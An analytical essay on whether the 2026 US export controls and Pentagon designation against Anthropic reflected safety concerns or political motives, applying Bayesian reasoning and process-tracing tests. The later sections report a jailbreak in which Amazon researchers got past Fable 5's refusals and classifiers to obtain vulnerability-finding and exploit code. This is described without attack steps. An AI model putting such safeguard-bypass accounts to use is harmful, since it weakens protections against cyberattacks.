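# Telling safety regulation of an AI developer from favouritism or publicity

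## The dispute over why governments act against AI developers

A government can restrict an AI developer by shutting it out of public contracts, blocking the release of a product, or requiring a licence to serve certain customers. When a government does this to one developer and leaves others alone, observers tend to disagree about why. Some accept the official claim of a danger, while others suspect a political grudge, a favour to a competitor, private gain by officials, or a bid for publicity.

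The US government took two such actions in 2026, both against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Early in the year the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage or manipulate. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's two newest models, then withdrew them eighteen days later. Within a week of the June action, commentators had published all of these suspicions.

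### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable AI systems at the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with extra protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests for help with hacking.

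A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Some are narrow and get the model to do one specific thing it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak gets it to engage in a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak, and it said that no tester had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed almost hour by hour. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's involvement puzzled many people because the company is a major investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke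 by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter followed at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

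In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints the Bloomberg report.

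An export control is a legal restriction on who may receive or use a technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States may count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The restriction therefore reached people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, though the legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents. There is a separate legal argument over whether typing a question to a remote model counts as receiving an export.

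Lawyers call this kind of document an is-informed letter. In it, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, to control sales to particular customers in China. It had never used one against all foreign nationals everywhere. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The use of a private letter also fed the argument about motive. The government did not publish it, and even people who read the leaked text found no reason in it, so outsiders had to infer one.

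Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Company engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and over the following days Anthropic trained a new classifier. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter listed the partners, all US organisations. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, as Axios' *Commerce Department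 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. The department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

### Four explanations

The **safety explanation** is that the government acted because of a danger and would have acted against any developer in the same position. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave this explanation in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his account, the government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had a working jailbreak, chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the administration then "reluctantly" issued the controls. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He described the jailbreak as providing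 the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein in a Lawfare article on both sides' positions.

In Sacks's version, the government acted because there was a danger and Anthropic refused to address it. Others on the government's side emphasized the refusal even more. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they are right, the fair comparison is with another developer that had a similar flaw and also declined to act on it.

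Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases of frontier models. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, but said that this action fell short of that. Its comment on motive was mild: "We believe this is a misunderstanding." This is weak evidence of what its executives privately thought, because a company that needs officials' permission to reopen its product has good reason not to accuse them of bad faith.

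On the **favouritism explanation**, the government acted because of who the developer is, either to punish it or to help a rival. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote on Substack on 16 June that "Anthropic is a political enemy of this Administration", and partly by its own choice. Nguyen (2026) quotes the remark in *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable*, a column for The Verge. It carries some weight because Ball had worked in the same administration. But Ball was mainly advising AI companies on how to behave, and in the same passage told every frontier developer that it now needed the government's approval. A requirement that applies to every developer is evidence against a pure grudge.

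Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, reasoned similarly but expressed only doubt. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, he said he was "a little skeptical because of their otherwise announced antipathy to this company" and wanted to see the basis for the order. A pseudonymous essay, luckyd3v's *Claude Fable 5, Grok, & the Letter That Only Got Sent Once*, raises the suspicion that the government was helping a rival. luckyd3v points out that the letter arrived on the day Elon Musk's SpaceX went public, and that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had drawn bans and lawsuits over sexualised images but no such letter. luckyd3v concedes that "None of this proves coordination", and the harms the essay lists for Grok differ in kind from hacking.

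The **graft explanation** is that officials acted for private gain, such as money, shares or donations. The Spectator Australia's *Is the White House trying to hurt Anthropic?* (15 June 2026) called the intervention "haphazard, incoherent, and possibly corrupt" and linked it to the administration's habits in anything touching the stock market. But the article identifies no official who profited and no trade or payment, and it judges general confusion about AI policy to be the most likely cause. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a firmer accusation in *The whole thing was a scam*, but it was about the Pentagon dispute, not the June controls. He complained that the government had banished Anthropic in favour of a competitor that had accepted similar terms and given more in campaign contributions.

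The **publicity explanation** is that someone staged the action, or welcomed it, for the attention it would bring to the company or the government. "It's IPO theater," wrote an unnamed reader in a comment under another of Marcus's posts, *Breaking news*. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for one shortly before. The commenter supposed that President Trump had not made enough money from SpaceX that day and had agreed to help Amodei "hype up Mythos". The comment gave no evidence and combined the publicity explanation with an accusation of graft. The Spectator Australia described and rejected a similar theory, that the affair was a marketing "hack" to make the product look scarce and powerful. It argued that a product a government may ban at any moment is a risky investment, and that the weekend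 looked more like an attack on Anthropic's valuation than a boost to it.

In *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) considered a related idea, that Anthropic, which had long called for regulation, might be provoking the government into regulating it. Siegler's own objection was that the administration seemed unwilling to regulate anyone else. That was a fair reading on 15 June, but it became less clear-cut on 26 June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners at the government's request.

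### Mixed motives, divided officials and honest mistakes

These explanations can overlap. Siegler's best guess was a misunderstanding about the jailbreak, made worse by hostility from the Pentagon dispute, which had left the administration with a "quicker trigger finger". On that view, the officials were really alarmed but would have been slower to act against a company they liked. Neither safety nor favouritism fully explains such a case, so an assessment needs to measure how far the hostility lowered the officials' threshold for acting.

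Not everyone in the government gave the same reason, either. Sacks pointed to the jailbreak and Amodei's refusal, but a person familiar with the matter said the controls came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said that officials had never raised China with it, according to Siegler. Nguyen, who had covered Trump's first term, took the conflicting stories as a sign that factions were briefing against one another. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the restrictions rested on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also said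 that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Without such a review, the government may never have agreed on a single reason.

Conflicting accounts do not by themselves show that anybody lied, because people could have been worried about both a jailbreak and a suspected intrusion in the same week. But one official's statement is evidence about that official's reason, and more evidence is needed to show that the same reason motivated the person who signed the letter.

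Poor procedure is also weak evidence of motive. On 4 August, five Democratic senators complained about ad hoc and opaque oversight of AI models in a letter published with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They still allowed that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns". Officials who believe they face an emergency will often skip normal procedures. They can also be sincere and wrong. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. If she is right, the officials misjudged the danger, but they may still have feared it.

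### The same danger from another developer

Most of the disagreement is about whether the government would have taken the same action against another developer that posed the same danger. If so, safety explains the decision, even if some officials enjoyed Anthropic's discomfort. Otherwise, something about Anthropic made the difference, and one would still need to find out whether it was politics, money or publicity.

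Within a week, on 18 June, a bipartisan group of House lawmakers wrote to the administration asking whether rival companies should expect similar treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). An administration official had already given Axios a partial answer. The official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

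That answer and Anthropic's complaint rest on different ideas of "the same danger". Anthropic compared what the models would do. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to do things that GPT-5.5 and weaker models would do without one, so Anthropic thought the government should have treated them all alike. The official compared the capabilities behind the safeguards. Fable 5 was Mythos with protections added, so a flaw in those protections might matter more than a similar flaw in a weaker model, even if the first person to exploit it got nothing remarkable. Several rivals posed the same danger on 12 June by Anthropic's measure, yet got no letter. If the official's measure is used instead, no rival did, and the government could not show even-handedness until another company built a model as capable as Mythos.

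## How evidence can separate one motive from another

If Anthropic's measure of the danger is right and officials were acting for safety, it is surprising that no other developer got a letter on 12 June. If the official's measure is right, officials would have sent exactly one letter whether they were alarmed or had a grudge, so the single letter does not help tell the two explanations apart.

Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. A fact that fits both equally well does not help to choose between them, even if it fits perfectly.

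### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend the version that compares two explanations by their odds:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the explanations, E is the evidence, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The first fraction after the equals sign is the prior odds, or how many times as probable H₁ seemed as H₂ before the evidence. The last fraction is the **likelihood ratio**, or how many times as probable the evidence is under H₁ as under H₂. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

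An analyst estimates a likelihood by assuming that an explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would then be. The estimate is useful only when compared with the estimate for a specific rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the crime scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

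The Pentagon dispute contains a similar case. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, while the two sides were still negotiating a contract. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk memo, emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which went largely in Anthropic's favour, the judge found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government argued that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech would have broken off the talks. The judge replied that officials could punish a company in public and then quietly make a deal.

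Both sides were comparing two explanations, fear of sabotage and punishment for speech. But officials might also have used the designation as leverage to win the contract term they wanted, in which case we would expect talks to continue. Fairfield and Charman advise anyone who thinks of a new explanation partway through to add it and start the comparison again.

Statements by people with a stake in the matter need similar care. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as "source S stated X" and ask how probable it is that this source would say this under each explanation. A senior official told Fox Business that dealings with Anthropic over the June flaw had created a lack of trust. An alarmed official would say that, but so would a vindictive one who needed a respectable reason, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An official who admitted that the technical case was weak would be much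 more informative, because someone defending the action has little reason to say so.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about the real cases. Suppose a government has restricted one AI developer, and an observer considers only three explanations. The observer then learns that the government has also restricted a rival, and later that it has published no criteria for either decision.

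| | Safety | Favouritism | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the government soon restricts a rival | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Probability after that news | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the government publishes no criteria | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Probability after both | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

To get the third row, multiply each starting probability by the chance below it, which gives 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02. These add up to 0.28, and dividing each by 0.28 makes them sum to one again. The last row comes from the same procedure, starting from the third. (The rows do not sum exactly to one because of rounding.)

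News of the second restriction is 3.3 times as probable if the motive is safety as it is if the motive is favouritism. The missing criteria are only 0.43 times as probable. The two ratios multiply to about 1.4, so an observer who began with even odds would lean slightly towards safety.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express such ratios in decibels, the unit used for loudness, following the statistician I. J. Good. The weight of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so weights add where ratios multiply. In the example, the second restriction adds 5.2 decibels in favour of safety and the missing criteria subtract 3.7, which leaves 1.5. Fairfield and Charman suggest that decisive evidence weighs about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, so by their standard the observer has learned very little.

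### When pieces of evidence overlap

The example treats the two pieces of evidence as independent under each explanation. It assumes, for instance, that if safety is the true explanation, learning about the rival does not change the chance that the government will publish criteria. This may well be false. The correct procedure is to estimate the probability of the second piece of evidence given both the explanation and the first piece.

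Suppose the motive is favouritism and officials restricted the rival as cover. They would probably also publish some criteria to make the cover more convincing. For an observer who already knows that the rival was restricted, the probability of missing criteria under favouritism is then lower, perhaps 0.4 instead of 0.7. The final probabilities become 0.625 for safety, 0.25 for favouritism and 0.125 for publicity.

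The opposite argument is just as plausible. A government that acts out of concern for safety, and has now dealt with two developers, has had time and reason to write down a standard. If that lowers the chance of missing criteria under the safety explanation from 0.3 to 0.15, and the other figures in the table stay the same, the probability of safety falls to 0.36 and that of favouritism rises to 0.50. A debatable assumption about how the two facts are connected has reversed the result. Fairfield and Charman warn that when pieces of evidence favour different explanations, small changes in the numbers can change which explanation is most probable.

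A more common mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. In a study of a Chilean tax reform, Fairfield and Charman had interviews in which a finance ministry official and a former president gave similar accounts of why the opposition had yielded. They treated the interviews as one piece of evidence because the two men's government had presumably arrived at a shared view of events. Likewise, when unnamed American officials give several news outlets the same story about Anthropic, the later reports add little to the first if the officials attended the same meetings or agreed on what to tell reporters.

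### Four tests from process tracing

In political science, process tracing means closely studying evidence from a single case to find out what caused an outcome. Stephen Van Evera described four tests for such evidence in 1997, and Andrew Bennett developed them in 2010. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the tests by whether failing one rules out an explanation and whether passing it is enough to establish the explanation.

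Passing a **straw-in-the-wind** test makes an explanation somewhat more plausible, and failing one makes it somewhat less so, but neither result is decisive. The Pentagon's whole written rationale for its measures against Anthropic was a four-page memo dated 2 March. President Trump and Hegseth had announced two of the three measures on social media three days earlier. Officials who needed a pretext would have written their reasons afterwards, but officials who had acted in haste on a real fear might have done the same.

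An explanation that fails a **hoop test** is ruled out, but one that passes is not necessarily true. If the jailbreak caused the June export controls, officials must have heard about it before they sent the letter. They did, because Amazon called on the evening of 11 June and the letter arrived the next afternoon. If the first call had come on 13 June, the jailbreak could not have been the reason. Passing the test is only weak evidence that it was the reason, because officials looking for an excuse could also have used Amazon's report.

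Passing a **smoking gun** test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only a little. A decision paper in which officials give a company's criticism of them as a reason for acting would pass. Michael's memo came close. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The district court took this as direct evidence that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive. In a parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington decided by two votes to one that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If the memo's complaint was really about an unreliable negotiating partner, it is closer to a straw in the wind. Collier notes that the same evidence can belong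 to different tests depending on what the researcher already knows and assumes.

Passing a **doubly decisive** test establishes one explanation and eliminates the others, while failing it eliminates that explanation. Neither Anthropic case has produced evidence this strong, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the government had published a capability threshold in advance and an outside laboratory had tested every developer's models without knowing whose they were. If officials then restricted every model above the threshold and none below it, favouritism would explain almost nothing about the decision. If they restricted only one of several models above it, the safety explanation would be very hard to defend. Collier cautions that social scientists can rarely eliminate a hypothesis for good.

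Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names, because evidence differs in strength by degree and a researcher can estimate the likelihoods directly. In one of Bennett's smoking-gun examples, the evidence had a probability of 0.2 under the favoured hypothesis and 0.05 otherwise. Fairfield and Charman consider that ratio of four to one, or 6 decibels, too weak to be called a smoking gun. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommended using the tests together with the newer Bayesian tools.

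The names are still a useful reminder that finding a piece of evidence can carry a very different weight from failing to find it. The following table uses invented probabilities to show why.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
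| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.01 | 98 | 0.02 |

The last column holds only if someone has looked in the right place. Few officials write down that they are punishing a critic, so not finding such a document proves little even after a thorough search, and almost nothing if the government has released only a handful of papers.

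### Present, contributing and necessary motives

People who argue over whether an action was "political" often mean different things by the word. They may mean that a motive such as dislike of the company was present, that it contributed to the decision, or that it was necessary, so the official would not have acted without it. An official may despise a company and still restrict it for reasons that would have applied to any company.

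Suppose that danger and hostility were both on officials' minds. There are then four possibilities:

- The danger alone would have led them to act, and hostility alone would not. Only the danger was necessary.
- Hostility alone would have been enough, and the danger alone would not. Only the hostility was necessary.
- Either would have been enough. Both may have contributed, but neither was necessary.
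- Neither would have been enough, and officials acted because they had both. Both were necessary.

The safety explanation holds if the danger alone would have led officials to impose the restriction. Siegler guessed that earlier hostility had given the administration a "quicker trigger finger" when it imposed the June controls. If the same jailbreak in a friendlier company's model would have led only to a phone call, the danger alone was not enough. If officials would have sent that company the same letter, only a few days later, hostility affected the timing but was not necessary for the restriction.

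Splitting up mixed motives in this way also lets us apply Bayes' rule as above, which requires explanations that exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman do something similar with politicians who may want both to serve voters and to enrich themselves, dividing the cases by which motive predominated. But this makes likelihoods harder to estimate, because it is harder to say how an official would behave if hostility made up a third of the reason than to say how a hostile official would behave.

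Different evidence is needed to show that hostility was present, that it contributed to the decision, and that the decision depended on it. Trump's post of 27 February, which called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", leaves little doubt that hostility was present. The reasons in the decision papers and the order of events can help show whether it contributed. Whether it was necessary depends on what officials would have done without it. The best evidence for that is a similar case without the hostility, involving either another developer or the same developer at an earlier date.

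The district court noted that Anthropic had barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout its two years of work with the Pentagon, and that the department had given it a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. The restrictions alone had therefore not made officials treat the company as a security risk. The government answered that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused the new contract term privately. Under American retaliation law, once a plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

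The comparison with earlier years is useful but imperfect, because more had changed than the public criticism. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon had begun to demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. If the Pentagon had come to see this term as essential, it might also have reacted badly to a refusal made in private.

### Why benefit is weak evidence of intent

When the government restricts one company, that company's competitors usually gain, whether officials wanted to help them or were thinking only about hackers. Suppose the chance that some rival benefits is 0.95 under favouritism and 0.90 under safety. The likelihood ratio in favour of favouritism is then about 1.06, or a quarter of a decibel. I. J. Good thought that people could not reliably distinguish degrees of belief finer than one decibel.

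A beneficiary found by searching after the event is weak evidence of favouritism. luckyd3v found it suspicious that the June letter arrived on the day SpaceX went public. That particular coincidence would be unlikely if the two events were unconnected, but a large AI company has many rivals, partners and investors, and any of them might have had a share sale, a product launch or a contract award that week. A motivated searcher would therefore be likely to find some coincidence of this kind, whatever the motive behind the letter.

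A benefit is better evidence of an improper motive when officials without one would have been unlikely to produce it. For example, a rule might exempt one competitor for no technical reason, or an official might buy shares in a rival shortly before an announcement. Even then, most of the evidence comes from the exemption or the purchase, and the benefit is mainly useful for deciding where to look. The same difficulty arises in tests for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favour an industry or one of its firms.

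### When people start from different beliefs

One objection is that the answer depends on where one starts. A sceptic might think favouritism 19 times as probable as safety, while a defender of the government thinks the reverse. Suppose both accept the likelihoods in the invented example, which multiply the odds in favour of safety by about 1.4. The sceptic's odds against safety fall to about 13 to 1, and the defender's odds in favour rise to about 27 to 1. They still disagree almost completely, even though they have interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

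The objection is correct about weak evidence, but strong evidence can overcome an unfavourable prior. A likelihood ratio of 19, or about 13 decibels, would bring the sceptic to even odds, and a ratio of 361 would bring the sceptic to where the defender began. Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors, or repeating the calculation with several priors to see how much the answer changes. People who cannot agree on a conclusion may at least agree on which way the evidence should move them.

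They may also find that they disagree about likelihoods rather than priors. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what would count as the same danger, so they would assign different likelihoods to the fact that no rival got a letter on 12 June. Fairfield and Charman think that locating such disagreements is one of the best uses of the method. They are more doubtful about the numbers, which they think can disguise vagueness with "false precision".

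Opponents can also agree beforehand on what would change their minds. On 13 June, a sceptic and a defender could each have written down how likely they thought the government was, under each explanation, to restrict another developer's next frontier model within three months. They would also have had to define a restriction. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The defender can call this equal treatment, and the sceptic can reply that a request is much milder than a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties. If they had agreed on a definition beforehand, they would already have decided whether a request counts.

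Such an agreement works best if the officials do not know about it or cannot easily influence the result. If everyone knows that restricting a second company will count as proof of good faith, a government with a grudge has a reason to impose light restrictions on one. The evidence then becomes more probable under favouritism, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

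## Technical evidence that the danger was real

The safety explanation is more plausible if the danger was real. In June 2026 the public evidence of danger came mostly from an unpublished report by Amazon's researchers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the report meant.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 just after its release when they found a way past some of its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and the government found out almost by accident, when Andy Jassy mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about something else. Later that day, he told Scott Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Much of this account comes from people familiar with Amazon,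 which is an investor in Anthropic and has reason to play down its part in the crackdown. If the account is accurate, Jassy raised the alarm but did not think the danger was unique to Anthropic.

Anthropic showed the report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models code with security flaws, a few publicly known and others planted. Fable 5 at first refused to look for the flaws, but the researchers got around the refusal and, after several manual steps, had scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and did not think it counted as a bypass.

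Anthropic said on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company's statement of 12 June had not mentioned this. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same code, since a script that checks whether a repair works can also show how to attack unrepaired software.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but in an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she said the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency that imposed the controls.

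Officials described something more alarming. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks said the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. If so, the technique gave access to far more than the few results that Moussouris and Anthropic describe. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* supports Sacks. It reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and that the NSA concluded users could remove the guardrails. This would be important evidence, because the NSA could have gone well beyond what Amazon tried. But it remains unconfirmed, and the detailed reconstructions by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan do not mention an NSA check.

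### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks said that Amodei had refused to act, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), describing the company's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said that it had not refused to resolve the problem. According to Fortune (2026), senior officials also told Politico that Bessent had warned Amodei during a call that he was making a bad decision.

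Both sides may be telling the truth. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model that afternoon and still been willing to work on its filters. It later spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and others and training a new classifier, so it could hardly have produced a tested fix within the 90 minutes it says it was given. Even if talks had begun several hours earlier, as officials say, taking the model down was probably the only way to comply that day.

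A refusal would help explain why officials moved from a request to an order. But it is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaw was, since a company might refuse to withdraw a product because the problem is trivial or because it has underestimated a serious one.

### Two standards for judging the danger

The government can judge a model by what it can do (an **absolute standard**) or only by what it adds to the models already available (an **added-risk standard**). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls these the capability-based and incremental-risk approaches.

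The Amazon findings support control under the absolute standard. Fable 5 found software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them, despite safeguards its developer had set up to block such requests. Other models can do the same, but that doesn't matter under this standard.

Under the added-risk standard, whether other models have the same capabilities is decisive. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore get everything in the report elsewhere, and a Chinese attacker could get it from a Chinese model.

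Dozens of security experts took the same view in an open letter. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who also signed, said that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is useful evidence about what other models can do.

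The government's best reply is to judge the whole model behind the safeguards, as the official who spoke to Axios did, and to treat Amazon's results as only a sample of what it could do. The answer under the added-risk standard then changes:

| | Judging only the results in Amazon's report | Judging the whole model behind the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute standard | Supports control of Fable 5, and of every other model that can do the same | Supports control |
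| Added-risk standard | Does not support control, because other models gave the same results | Supports control if jailbreaks could reach abilities that other models lack |

There is good evidence that the underlying model had such abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the earlier Mythos Preview in the spring and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

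The government's case, at its strongest, is that Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. It then released one to the public, relying only on safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities. Outside researchers got past part of those safeguards within about two days, and nobody could know how much further the next team would get. Hoefer adds that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

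Anthropic replied that its filters blocked many probably harmless requests as a wide safety margin, so a user could get past the outer part of the filter without reaching anything dangerous. It said Amazon's technique had done only that. The comparison with Opus 4.8 supports Anthropic's account. According to CyberScoop, that model's documentation describes it as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity. If Opus 4.8 could match everything in Amazon's report, then the report did not show anyone reaching the abilities that set Mythos apart.

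It could still be a warning that someone soon would. But AISI found some kind of bypass in every system it tested, although the strength of protection varied widely, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Researchers would therefore probably have found a bypass in Fable 5 whether its safeguards were poor or unusually good. It would have been more informative to know how much effort they needed and how much they could then get the model to do.

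Each standard also has practical problems. Hoefer points out that nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so the absolute standard could cover almost all of them. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine". The added-risk standard keeps controls rare, but it requires an agency to know what every other available model can do. Hoefer suspects that governments will gradually adopt the absolute standard because it is easier to administer.

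### What neutral bodies tested

Anthropic's comparison of nine models is the most detailed public evidence about the jailbreak, but Anthropic had a lot to gain from the result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the Commerce Department, and AISI were well placed to check it. Neither appears to have published a test of Amazon's claim.

Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is only the company's summary, though Anthropic would have been reckless to misreport the views of a regulator that had just lifted the controls. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards it had treated as inadequate. But very strong safeguards can still have one serious gap,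 and Anthropic did not say what CAISI thought of Amazon's technique.

AISI had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic said on 12 June that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total on this testing. The public also has only Anthropic's account that they found no universal jailbreak. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, reviewed Anthropic's published safety documentation for the two models, but its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that it assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was and did not set out to test the models.

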